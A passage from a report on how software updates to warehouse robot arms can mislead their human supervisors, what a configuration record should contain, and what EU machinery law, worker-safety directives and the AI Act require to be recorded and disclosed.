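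There is much less evidence that such updates have hurt anyone than that people have been hurt by robots they wrongly thought were safe to approach. None of the accounts of these deaths attributes the robot's movement to a new software version or policy. This is not much reassurance, because Layne judged that most of the deaths in his count involved traditional industrial robots, and he did not record whether anyone had recently changed their programs. If a newly reprogrammed arm had killed someone clearing a jam, he would have counted it as a maintenance death. To identify an update as the cause, an investigator would need to know which version was running and what had changed, and would ideally reproduce the movement with both the old and new versions.

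Near misses could provide earlier evidence, but they rarely become public. The reported movement in test mode at Dundee became public through a lawsuit, after a man had died.

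## What a supervisor must know about a robot's configuration

A supervisor needs to know what matters about a robot's software version before making the next decision, and rarely has time to look anything up. Supervisors therefore rely on what psychologists call a mental model, their understanding of what the robot can do, where it goes wrong and what it will do next. People build this model mostly from experience, so a change to the robot can make the model wrong without anyone noticing.

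### Losing track of a machine's mode

Airline pilots met this problem when computers took over much of the work in the cockpit. For *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) had 20 pilots each fly a simulated 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in regular service, and six were finishing their training on it. The study examined the flight management system, which can control the aircraft's path, speed and altitude in many modes. It can also change mode without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude.

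Before take-off, the researchers asked each of the 20 pilots how to abort the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed, the automatic throttle is still driving the engines to take-off power, so a pilot who pulls the throttle levers back must also disconnect the automatic throttle, or the levers may move forward again. Sixteen pilots didn't mention disconnecting it, and only three of them realised their mistake when the researchers asked about it directly. Only one pilot correctly predicted the full sequence of mode indications during the take-off run.

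Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, so ordinary flights would rarely have exposed these gaps. Some pilots could recite a fact about the system but not apply it when they needed to. Some also overestimated how well they understood the system, and one comment afterwards was "I never knew that I did not know this."

The pilots only described how they would abandon the take-off, and some might have done better if they had actually had to do it. But the 14 experienced pilots averaged about 8,500 flying hours, far more practice than most warehouse supervisors will get with a robot.

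Behind Human Error's *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* defines a mode error as an action that would suit one configuration of a device, taken when the device is in another. Suppose a start button moves an arm one step in test mode but starts the whole cycle in automatic mode. A technician who thinks the arm is in test mode presses the button to move the gripper slightly, and the arm begins to sort parcels. The technician knows what the button does in both modes and is wrong only about which mode is active.

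### When a more accurate model makes the joint result worse

A software update can cause similar confusion without changing any mode. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with an online game in which people labelled 150 objects as defective or not. A simulated assistant recommended a label for each object. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct label worked out for them, but earned nothing for doing so.

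At first the assistant was right 80% of the time, so a player who accepted every answer would earn nothing on average. But the errors followed a pattern, such as always occurring on blue squares. A player who learned the pattern exactly could earn an average of 3.2 cents per object by accepting only the answers that fell outside it.

Halfway through, the researchers raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. For one group of players, the errors kept the same pattern. For another, the pattern narrowed, for example to only small blue squares, so the assistant made no new kinds of error. For a third, the assistant began to make errors on objects it had previously labelled correctly. Until the third group learned the new pattern, it did worse than it would have with the old, less accurate assistant. Performance improved when the update added no new errors.

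The payments help explain why. A player who knew exactly where the updated assistant went wrong could earn 3.4 cents per object, only 0.2 cents more than before the update, while one who lost track and accepted all its recommendations would earn 1 cent. Bansal and colleagues deliberately set a high penalty for mistakes, and labelling coloured shapes is much simpler than supervising a robot, so the size of the effect would differ in a warehouse.

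They also proposed a way to measure how compatible an update is with what users have learned:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A compatibility score of 1 means the new version makes no new errors. When the researchers retrained models that predicted reoffending, loan defaults and hospital deaths, every model became more accurate, but the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The retraining increased the number of training examples from 200 to 5,000, a much larger change than in most updates, so the scores are probably lower than a typical engineer would see.

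People may not notice an update. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, had 252 people search for matching faces in photographs from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches, and the software sometimes switched between an old face-recognition model and a much more accurate one. After each search, participants judged whether the model had changed since the last one, and they were right 49% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where there was one and 62% of those where there wasn't, so they could not rely on their impressions to detect a change.

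Most of the model's improvement also didn't carry over to the results people got when using it. The new model found 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the old one, but the share of correct matches on their screens that people identified rose only from 56% to 63%. They were no better at avoiding false matches. However, each participant compared the models after a single search, while a crew chief sees thousands of picks and might eventually notice a pattern.

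Nobody appears to have repeated Bansal's experiment with a supervisor and an industrial robot, but there is evidence for parts of the argument, including that updates can make a robot worse. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) retrained a policy on human corrections, and the policy's success rate fell by 30% on a task with books and 15% on one with a belt. Leaving the original policy unchanged and training a small additional policy to adjust its movements raised success by 60% and 50%, respectively.

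Some evidence also suggests that people judge robots by results. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people adjusted a slider whenever their trust in a robot that stowed objects changed. When they were asked afterwards what had changed their trust, 85% of their answers mentioned accuracy or where the robot put things. If supervisors learn about robots in the same way, those who don't see where parcels end up have little reason to revise their picture of the robot. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) used a video to update people's picture of a robot and measured their trust before and after, but people can trust a robot less without knowing which of its picks to check.

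### An example with 1,000 picks

Suppose a supervisor can see every pick before the parcel reaches the sorter, but has time to closely check only the kinds of parcel known to cause errors. The old policy makes 100 errors per 1,000 picks, all on black bags. The supervisor knows this, checks the black bags and catches 90 of the errors, so ten reach the sorter.

Engineers then release a policy that makes only 60 errors on the same parcels. Twenty are on black bags, and 40 are on padded silver envelopes, which the old policy had handled without a mistake. The supervisor keeps checking black bags and catches 18 of the 20 errors there, but misses all 40 on the envelopes.

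| Per 1,000 picks | Old policy | New policy, supervisor not told | New policy, supervisor told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on black bags | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors on silver envelopes | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Errors the supervisor catches | 90 | 18 | 54 |
| Errors left | 10 | 42 | 6 |

The robot's own accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%, yet more than four times as many errors reach the sorter. If the supervisor knows about the envelopes and has time to check them just as carefully, six errors get through, fewer than with the old policy. At 1,500 picks an hour, an uninformed supervisor would let through 48 more errors an hour than before. If the first complaint about a lost envelope arrives two days later, about 2,300 additional errors could have gotten through by then.

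The compatibility score would have given little warning. The new policy succeeds on 860 of the 900 picks that the old one got right, a high score of 0.96, but all 40 new errors are on parcels that the supervisor has learned to ignore. Engineers should therefore also list the new errors by kind and compare the list with what supervisors currently check.

A threshold change can be even more misleading, because it can look like progress. Suppose an arm asks for help 50 times per 1,000 picks, and an engineer lowers the threshold so that it asks only 20 times. The arm now handles 30 more picks alone and gets 85% of them right on average, whereas a crew chief would have got 98% right. Errors rise by about four per 1,000 picks. But the arm also spends three minutes less waiting for answers, and a manager's screen shows fewer requests and faster sorting.

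Having the arm ask for help less often may save money, depending on what an error costs. If each request costs $2.50, the company saves $75 per 1,000 picks. The additional errors cost about $20 at $5 each, but about $195 at $50 each. A supervisor who doesn't know about the change may check the arm's picks less often while it is making more errors.

### What belongs in the record

A configuration record should contain facts that would change someone's decision. It should start with the tasks and objects that engineers have approved, because the supervisor must first decide whether the robot should attempt a case. If engineers have not approved the arm for liquids, the supervisor should send a leaking bottle to a local worker, even if the suggested grasp looks good.

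Supervisors need a list of the robot's known failures so they know where to look closely. Each entry should include the conditions under which the failure occurs, what to do and what might go wrong with the remedy. For example, *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (2026) tests whether learned policies can switch to a new instruction partway through a task. When the researchers changed the target object before the robot had grasped anything, the policy π0.5 completed none of 50 trials. It completed 20 when the robot first returned to its starting position. A supervisor who wants such a robot to pick up something else should therefore send it back to its starting position first, though it will still fail more often than not.

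If the robot is holding an object, it has to let go before it returns. Letting go and returning also helped with some changes of object, but the object fell in 49 of 50 trials with each policy. It did not consistently help when only the destination changed. An entry with only the instruction to send the robot back could therefore lead to a broken jar.

Supervisors and nearby workers need to know the robot's limits on space, speed and load to decide where people can stand and what the arm can lift. The record should show which limits are enforced by a safety function and which are applied only by the task software, since a bad policy could exceed the software limits. It should also list any neighbouring robot that can reach into the cell, information that might have warned Wanda Holbrook.

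A worker deciding whether to approach the arm needs to know the active mode. The mode may change several times an hour, so a display at the gate should show it live. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes a requirement that the system notify the operator whenever a safety-critical operation changes mode. A remote supervisor should see this notice beside the parcel image, where they are already looking.

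Anyone about to enter the cell needs to know about bypasses. The entry should state which device is suspended, who suspended it, why, and when the bypass must end. A bypass should also switch on a warning, because people easily miss a light that has gone out. In the cockpit study, the researchers cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, which made its indications disappear from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The record should say "none" when there are no bypasses, because a blank could also mean that nobody checked.

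Knowing a robot's software and policy versions helps a supervisor judge whether past experience still applies. This matters even on a day without updates, because two arms that look identical may run different versions. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who uses the same diagnostic system at two hospitals and gets different answers for identical patients because each hospital has updated its copy separately. A supervisor who covers warehouses in two cities could see robots handle identical parcels differently for the same reason.

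A supervisor needs to know the robot's threshold for asking for help to interpret the times when it doesn't ask. If the threshold changes with the time of day or the number of available staff, the configuration record should include the rule for those changes. It should also state what the robot does when nobody answers its request.

The record should also list everyone who can command the robot, because a supervisor who has paused it needs to know whether anyone else can restart it. In Goseong, a restart killed a man who was still inside the cell. An undated online guide, Physical AI Lab's *Robot Operator Interfaces*, warns that people beside a robot can become confused if a remote person takes control without a signal. The guide cites no research, but a light that shows when someone is controlling the robot remotely would be cheap.

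Finally, supervisors need to know what changed, when and why it changed, and which tests were run beforehand, so that they can decide what to check more closely. A notice that only announces a new model isn't enough. Mohanty and colleagues also gave ten regular users of a photo-matching website a button to switch between the old and new models, without explaining the difference. Over two weeks the users developed conflicting theories about how each model worked. One thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time.

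Supervisors need to know why a robot's behaviour has changed, because the same change can have different causes. *Multi-Objective Adaptation After Deployment* (2026), a position paper on remote robot teams, distinguishes between a policy that has got worse, a shift in the trade-off between goals, and a change in the operator's priorities. If an arm slows down after an update, a supervisor might report a fault even though engineers deliberately made it gentler with fragile parcels.

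### A filled-in record for the parcel arm

An invented record for the arm in the example might look like this at the start of a morning shift.

| Item | Arm 7, 14 October, 06:00 |
|---|---|
| Approved work | Single parcels from belt 2 to the sorter. No glass, liquids or loose batteries. |
| Known failures | Per 1,000 picks, about 20 errors on black bags and 40 on silver envelopes. Check both closely. |
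| Limits | Cell 7 and the first 50 cm of cell 8. Top speed 2 metres a second. Parcels up to 8 kg. |
| Mode | Automatic at 06:00. See the gate display for the current mode. |
| Bypasses | None at 06:00. |
| Versions | Policy 4.2, vision model 11. Safety settings match the approved checksum. |
| Threshold for asking | 0.90 at all hours. Parcel goes to the reject bin after 60 seconds without an answer. |
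| Who can command it | Crew chief: choice of pick. Technician at the cell: mode. Person at the gate: reset after a protective stop. |
| Last change | 12 October, 14:00. Policy 4.2 replaced 4.1 to reduce errors on black bags. On the same 1,000 recorded picks, errors fell from 100 to 60, but the 40 on silver envelopes are new. Lead engineer approved it after 500 more picks on this arm. Policy 4.1 is ready to restore. |

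A crew chief can read this in less than a minute, and the entries on known failures and the last change are the most useful. The entry on limits matters most to someone working in cell 8, who might not otherwise think of arm 7 as a danger.

### Keeping the record accurate

An out-of-date record can be worse than none, because people may rely on it. Reading facts such as versions, thresholds, modes and bypasses directly from the robot is the safest way to keep them current. If the connection fails, the display should show "unknown" and the time of the last reading, because an old value looks like a current one. People still have to write the entries on known failures and the reasons for changes, and each entry should have an owner and a review date.

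Engineers can detect changes to the safety settings with a checksum, a short code that software calculates from a file. The engineer who approves the settings saves the code, and the system recalculates it at every start and compares the two. If somebody raises the speed limit, the codes will almost certainly differ. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an accidental change is very unlikely to produce the same code, although an attacker might be able to craft a change that does.

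A matching checksum doesn't prove that the settings are right. If an engineer approved the wrong gripper weight, the checksum will still match on every shift. It also won't change if a forklift knocks a scanner out of line or a technician fits a heavier gripper without entering the new weight. Someone must inspect the cell and measure the stopping distance after hardware changes.

Someone other than the developer should approve a new policy before engineers release it. The reviewer should compare the old and new policies on recorded scenes and look at every case that only the new one gets wrong. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) call these cases negative flips in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*. The reviewer can then reject the update, send it back for more training, or release it with a warning. Engineers must also review the risk assessment when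 they change a limit or fit a heavier gripper. According to the preamble to the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the assessment should also cover foreseen software updates.

The engineers can also reduce the number of new errors, so that supervisors have less to learn. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty during training for errors that the old model did not make. At first, this often made the new model more compatible with the old one with little loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more. Schumann and colleagues blended the parameters of the old and new models, which reduced these new errors while keeping the improvement in accuracy. A new model that copies the old one too closely will also copy its mistakes. Both groups tested classifiers, which assign labels, and blending two robot policies might work less well.

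Supervisors should hear about configuration changes at shift handover. The notice should cover everything since that person's last shift, because a list of yesterday's changes isn't enough for someone returning from two weeks' holiday. Practising is also better than reading. For example, an incoming supervisor could judge five recorded picks of silver envelopes, some of them wrong, and see the answers immediately. This takes about a minute and tests whether the person can use the warning. Pilots in the cockpit study could not always use facts they knew.

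A staged release limits the damage from errors that the tests missed. Engineers first put the new policy on one arm and have an inspector check its picks. If a particular error occurs once in 1,000 picks, the inspector must check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This takes the arm two hours if the inspector checks every pick, or 20 hours if the inspector checks one in ten. During this time, arms run different policies side by side, so the supervisor's screen must show which policy version each request came from.

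If the new policy causes trouble, engineers need to be able to roll it back by restoring the previous version and its threshold. Supervisors must also know about the rollback, or they will keep checking silver envelopes while the old policy makes 100 errors on black bags.

Fleets that update their policies within seconds can't notify people of every version. A company could let the robots learn continuously in a test area and release one reviewed version to the working arms each week. This would slow down learning, but supervisors would have a week to get used to each version.

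### What different people need to see

A worker beside the cell mainly needs to know whether the arm could move, whether it is safe to enter, how to stop the arm and whom to call. A light and a short message at the gate can convey this, for example "Waiting for remote answer. Arm may move." The worker also needs to know that the arm's movements may have changed since yesterday, but not which policy version it is running.

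The supervisor needs to know the robot's known failures, the threshold, recent changes and the current mode. A remote supervisor also needs to know about conditions at the cell that the camera doesn't show, such as an open gate or a technician working on the next conveyor. If the person at the cell has taken control, the supervisor's screen should show this to explain why a click has no effect.

A maintenance technician needs more detail about physical hazards: every source of energy, where to disconnect each one, which neighbouring robots can reach into the cell, and any bypass or recent change to the safety settings. The technician should use lockout even if the record lists no hazards.

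All three views should use the same data. If the supervisor's screen shows automatic mode while the sign at the gate shows manual, one of them is wrong and could mislead someone. A worker who notices the mismatch should assume the arm can move until someone finds the cause.

### Objections to keeping a record

People often don't read long manuals, so supervisors may miss a warning. If half of them miss the one about silver envelopes, an average of 24 errors per 1,000 picks will get through, compared with ten under the old policy. The new policy does better only if about 90% of supervisors know about the warning and act on it. Engineers should therefore not release such a policy with only an email to warn supervisors. They could show the warning on the screen whenever a silver envelope appears, or send all silver envelopes to a supervisor until the next update. Neither option requires supervisors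 to remember the warning, though the second creates more requests.

Too much information could overload supervisors. Sarter and Woods describe how people can get lost among computer displays and fail to find the data they need at that moment. If 60 robot arms each have two small changes a week, a supervisor who is notified of every change gets 120 notices a week and will probably start ignoring them. Hatherley considers regular reports on model changes as one remedy for updates that users can't understand, but warns that every available remedy has serious limitations or creates new risks.

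A company can give supervisors less to keep track of by notifying them only of changes that should make them act differently. For example, new errors in handling silver envelopes should appear on the supervisor's screen, while a faster network driver can be listed only in the full history. The company will sometimes misjudge which changes matter, so supervisors should be able to open the full history when a robot surprises them. To check whether the notifications are working, the company can ask a few supervisors which parcels they are watching and compare their answers with the current list of errors.

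The objection that nobody can fully describe a learned policy is harder to answer. Engineers can list every setting of a conventional robot and still miss some of its behaviour, but they can at least read its program. A policy's behaviour depends on millions or billions of internal values, and Hatherley points out that even a small update can greatly change that behaviour. Mohanty and colleagues add that it is often too expensive to test a model in every situation where people might use it, which is one reason companies release updates without much explanation.

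But a supervisor can make better decisions without a full description. *DTU-Bench* found through repeated trials that returning to the starting position helped π0.5 switch to a new object, without having to explain every internal value of the model. The record can likewise list the number of tests and failures for each kind of parcel. If an arm has handled 500 cardboard boxes without an error, engineers can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar boxes is below 0.6%. After only ten glass jars without an error, its true error rate could be as high as 26% at the same confidence level. If nobody has tested a kind of parcel, the entry should be "not tested", and the supervisor should treat the robot's confidence with suspicion.

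## What law and standards require to be recorded and disclosed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires some of the facts in arm 7's configuration record, but often for inspectors rather than the people who work with the arm. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Its duties fall mainly on manufacturers, which include a warehouse that builds a robot cell for its own use. Robots placed on the EU market under the old directive don't have to meet the new requirements unless somebody later modifies them substantially, so many robots working in Europe will remain exempt for years.

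### What a robot must identify and record

Annex III of the Regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements, and Section 1.1.9 covers protecting a machine from accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and be able to provide this information at all times in an easily accessible form. It must also collect evidence of interventions in its software, legitimate or not, and of changes to its software or configuration.

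The duty to identify software covers the parcel arm's safety layer but probably not its picking policy, because the arm's speed limit and gate switch work regardless of which policy it runs. A display could therefore meet the requirement without showing that policy 4.2 replaced 4.1 on 12 October.

The duty to collect evidence is wider. Read literally, it applies when an engineer lowers a robot's help-request threshold from 0.90 to 0.80, because the threshold is part of the configuration. A manufacturer could argue that section 1.1.9, which is about corruption, should cover only settings that affect safety. The European Commission's machinery expert group endorsed guidance on the section on 5 November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, but such guidance isn't legally binding.

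Section 1.2.1, on control systems, requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. An arm that learned to pick up the contents of a burst box one by one might break this rule if its defined task is to move whole parcels.

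The Regulation requires several kinds of record, with different readers and time limits.

| Record | How long it must be available | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the software needed for safe operation | At all times | Not restricted |
| Evidence of changes to software or configuration | No period given | Not stated |
| Log of interventions and of new versions of safety software | Five years after the upload | National authority, on request |
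| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines | One year after collection | National authority, on request |
| Technical documentation | At least ten years | National authority |
| Instructions for use, if digital | The robot's expected lifetime, and at least ten years | User |

The five-year and one-year records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. Under Section 1.2.1, a supervisor who wants to know what changed overnight therefore has no right to see them, and neither does a worker injured by the robot. On a strict reading, the restriction also protects supervisors, because an employer couldn't use the records to count how often each supervisor had stopped a robot.

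The evidence of changes under section 1.1.9 has no such restriction. A manufacturer could show it at the gate and on the supervisor's screen, and a warehouse could make this a condition of purchase. But the Regulation doesn't require either of them to do so.

The time limits may also be too short. The five years run from the upload, so the log of a safety software installation could expire while the arm is still running that version. The one-year limit could expire before a serious investigation ends. The Michigan inquiry into Ronald Adams's death was still open after 15 months. If the same limit had applied there, the manufacturer could have deleted the robot's decision data by then, unless an authority had obtained it.

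The technical documentation may contain the information a supervisor would find most useful. If a machine is autonomous, remotely driven or sensor-fed and its safety depends on sensor data, the documentation must, where appropriate, describe the system's capabilities and limitations and how the manufacturer tested it. But the manufacturer keeps this documentation for the authorities. Users get the instructions, which must cover the intended use, known kinds of misuse, remaining risks and how to clear a blockage safely.

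The Regulation defines those instructions as information that the manufacturer provides when the machine first goes on the market or into service. Its preamble adds that documentation should be as up to date as possible. This does not clearly require manufacturers to send every user a new list of known failures after every update.

### What operators should have to watch and understand

Section 1.1.6 requires manufacturers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress to the minimum possible. They must take account of several principles. One is to avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration, which is consistent with Bainbridge's doubts about watching a quiet display for more than half an hour. Another is to avoid a work rate set by the machine. A crew chief who answers 600 requests an hour works at the robots' pace, so a manufacturer should at least consider how to slow or spread the requests.

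Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour should also communicate what it is going to do, and why, in a way that operators can understand. A sign such as "Waiting for remote answer. Arm may move" covers what the arm may do. Explaining why it will move is harder when a policy turns images directly into movements. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, Annex III requires the manufacturer only to come as close to it as possible.

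The Regulation defines operators as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A crew chief who chooses the robot's picks probably qualifies, but a worker at the next conveyor does not. The duty to explain planned actions to operators therefore excludes some people whom those actions could surprise.

Section 1.7.1.1 of the Regulation requires the information needed to control a machine to be unambiguous and not so extensive that it overloads the operator. This supports notifying supervisors only of changes that affect their decisions.

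Section 1.6.4 requires designers to limit the need for operators to intervene, and to make unavoidable interventions easy and safe. The section is in the part on maintenance, so it is a stronger reason to prevent jams than to keep an arm from requesting help with choosing a parcel. Fewer jams would also mean fewer dangerous visits to the cell.

Other sections address the hidden states that appeared in the accident reports. Under section 1.2.5, a machine whose modes need different protective measures must have a selector that people can lock in each clearly marked position, or an equivalent that restricts functions to certain operators. If the machine has to run with a protective device disabled, selecting that mode must:

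- switch off all other modes;
- allow hazardous movements only while someone holds a control;
- reduce the risk of those movements and prevent hazards from linked sequences; and
- keep the machine's sensors from triggering them.

If a design can't meet all four conditions, the selector must activate other measures that make the work area safe. The lawsuit over Adams's death alleges almost the opposite, that a washer had been bypassed but the arm beside it could still move.

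Section 1.2.2 covers the kind of restart that killed the man in Goseong. From every control position, the operator must be able to check that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning early enough for people to leave or prevent the start. Using one control position must disable the others, except for their stop controls.

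### What a remote supervisor of a mobile robot may do

The Regulation uses "supervisor" in a narrower sense than most factories do. Section 3.1.1 defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery, which performs its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. The supervisory function is the remote link the supervisor uses to check on the machine from time to time, receive alerts and give limited orders. These rules could cover someone who oversees mobile warehouse robots, but not the crew chief for a fixed robot arm.

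Section 3.2.4 lets a supervisor order a machine only to start, stop, or move to a safe position and state. The supervisor may give these orders only when the protective devices are working and he or she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly. Under this section, a supervisor therefore couldn't restart a robot whose scanner a technician had bypassed, or one in an aisle the supervisor couldn't see in person or by camera.

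The link must also give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert them when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires them to step in. A complete view is hard to achieve because a single camera can miss a person behind a pallet. The machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function isn't active, so a robot that loses its network connection presumably has to stop.

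Section 3.3 requires the machine's control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even when following a supervisor's order. For mobile robots, this makes the safety engineers' view that protection must not depend on the supervisor a legal requirement.

These rules apply less clearly to ordinary remote assistance. Suppose a mobile robot with an arm asks which of two boxes to pick up. Choosing a box is not one of the permitted orders, so on a strict reading the answer has to reach the robot through some other function. On a looser reading, the limits apply only to orders about the machine's own movement and safety, so they don't cover a choice between boxes, which is a task instruction.

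If the person steers the robot with a joystick, the Regulation treats that person as a driver. The robot must then stop automatically if the driver loses control, a fault appears in a safety-related part, or an expected signal doesn't arrive in time. IBF Solutions reported in November 2026 that the official explanations for autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished, two months before manufacturers had to apply the rules.

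### When an update makes the user a manufacturer

A company that substantially modifies a robot takes on the manufacturer's duties and must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the requirements. Under the old directive, companies and their advisers had to judge for themselves which changes were substantial, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. The new definition is more precise, and a change must meet every part of it to count as substantial.

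The change may be physical or digital. It must come after the robot has gone on the market or into service, and the manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it. It must also create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and require either additional safeguards that involve changing the safety control system or additional measures to keep the robot stable or strong enough.

| Change to the parcel arm | Is it substantial? |
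|---|---|
| A new policy makes more errors on silver envelopes but stays within the same safety limits | No, because it endangers nobody |
| The manufacturer releases a faster version that it planned and assessed from the start | No, because the manufacturer planned it |
| The warehouse fits an unforeseen, heavier gripper and must add a scanner and reprogram the safety controller | Yes |
| The warehouse fits the same gripper but only has to move a fence further out | Probably not, because the safety control system stays the same |

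Most changes that would mislead a crew chief therefore don't count as substantial. The definition is meant to protect people from new physical risks, not to prevent lost envelopes, so a company can't use it to decide which updates supervisors need to hear about.

The Regulation requires the original risk assessment to cover hazards from the machine's intended evolution. This limits how broadly a manufacturer can describe future updates to make them count as "planned". Assessing every policy that a fleet might learn over the next five years is hard, so it helps greatly to have a separate safety layer that limits what any policy can make the robot do. The manufacturer can then assess that layer instead.

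### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

The Regulation has stricter assessment rules for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for similar systems built into a machine. Manufacturers must involve a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state, in the assessment. Neither the Regulation's general definitions nor those in Annex III explain what "self-evolving" means.

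On the narrow reading, "self-evolving" covers only systems that keep learning after release. The ordinary meaning of the words supports this. If the legislators had meant every neural network, "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning". The Regulation also mentions a learning phase and an intended evolution of behaviour.

On the wide reading, it also covers a network that engineers have trained and then frozen, because the network's behaviour still came from data. One ground for putting a product on the stricter list is uncertainty about how to assess its risks, and that uncertainty remains after training stops. Thumm and colleagues' model for predicting people's movements produced uncertainty estimates that were far too low until they corrected them, even though the model was not learning during the test.

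The narrow reading fits the rule's wording better, although the wide one fits its purpose. The choice affects how a frozen network that detects people near an arm would be classified. On the narrow reading, it would fall into the Regulation's category of devices that detect people. Manufacturers of these devices may do their own assessment if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. No harmonised standards on AI are yet available under the Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe. For now, a manufacturer would probably need a notified body on either reading.

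The dispute will matter more once such standards exist. The group writing the Commission's guide had not fully approved its draft on AI safety functions by October 2026, according to IBF Solutions.

### What employers must tell workers

The Machinery Regulation's requirements are aimed at manufacturers, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*. The regulation leaves member states free to set rules that protect workers who use machines. A worker's right to information comes mainly from two older directives, which each member state has put into national law.

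Article 8 of Directive 2009/104/EC, on work equipment, requires employers to give workers adequate information about the equipment they use, including foreseeable abnormal situations, in a form they can understand. Employers must also make workers aware of dangers from equipment in their immediate work area, and of changes that affect them, even if they don't use the equipment themselves. A worker at the next conveyor, whom the Machinery Regulation does not count as an operator, is therefore entitled to know if a robot arm can now reach into the neighbouring cell.

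Directive 89/391/EEC, the general law on workplace health and safety, requires employers to consult workers or their representatives when introducing new technology, and to train workers when equipment changes. Employers must also let workers act against serious and imminent danger when they can't reach a manager, and may not penalize them for doing so unless they were careless or negligent. This protects someone who stops an arm because a colleague is inside the cell, but may not protect someone who stops it because parcels are going down the wrong chute.

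The directives don't require a dated record of every configuration change or specify how soon after an update employers must tell workers about it. Because the directives concern health and safety, an employer could comply without mentioning new errors on silver envelopes. They bind employers under the national laws of member states, so a remote operator in Bangalore can't rely on them, even when the robot is in Germany.

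### How machinery left the AI Act's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, would have added duties for some robots. As adopted, it treats AI as high-risk if the AI is either a safety component of a product or the product itself, and product law requires an independent assessment. A network that stops an arm when it detects a person could qualify, but a policy that only chooses parcels, behind a separate safety layer, normally would not.

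For high-risk systems, Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires instructions that describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and any changes to its performance that the provider has planned. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, reject its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

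*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed these direct duties for machinery. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's Annex I that is subject to only a few of the Act's articles. The European Commission must now add the relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that legislators have empowered it to adopt. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

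According to EUROGIP, the change is meant to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments, one of a safety component under the AI Act and another of the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. The European Union says it aims to keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act. EUROGIP adds that the actual effect will depend on the content of the delegated acts.

Trade unions already wanted more than the AI Act offered, and in 2022 the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called for a separate directive on algorithmic systems at work. Under the Omnibus, the delegated acts must reflect the requirements in Articles 13 and 14, along with those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. For workers, the main weakness is that this list omits Article 26, which covers an employer's duties to inform staff and give supervisors authority. The delegated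 acts are also a poor place for those duties, because they add design requirements to Annex III.

Directive 89/391/EEC partly fills this gap by requiring consultation and training, but it doesn't specifically require a competent person with authority to oversee the AI. Losing Article 26 matters less because it would not have covered most picking policies anyway.

Another weakness is that the Machinery Regulation applies about 18 months before the deadline for the delegated acts. During that period, its existing safety requirements apply, but the AI Act's more detailed rules on oversight do not. Parliament and the member states' governments have two months to object to the acts, and can extend this to four, so the Commission needs to adopt them by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. If it is late, Articles 13 and 14 will not apply to machinery in the meantime.

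The Omnibus also weakened the AI Act's general duty on staff knowledge. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Read literally, this weaker duty no longer applies to high-risk AI in machinery, but still applies to ordinary picking software.

Software that manages supervisors may face stricter rules than the robots they supervise. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists workforce management among the uses for which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027. A system that evaluates crew chiefs by how they answer a robot's requests for help could fall under Article 26, although the robot arm itself does not. Legal 500 advises companies not to expect another delay, because the new dates don't depend on when standards are ready.

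### United States practice

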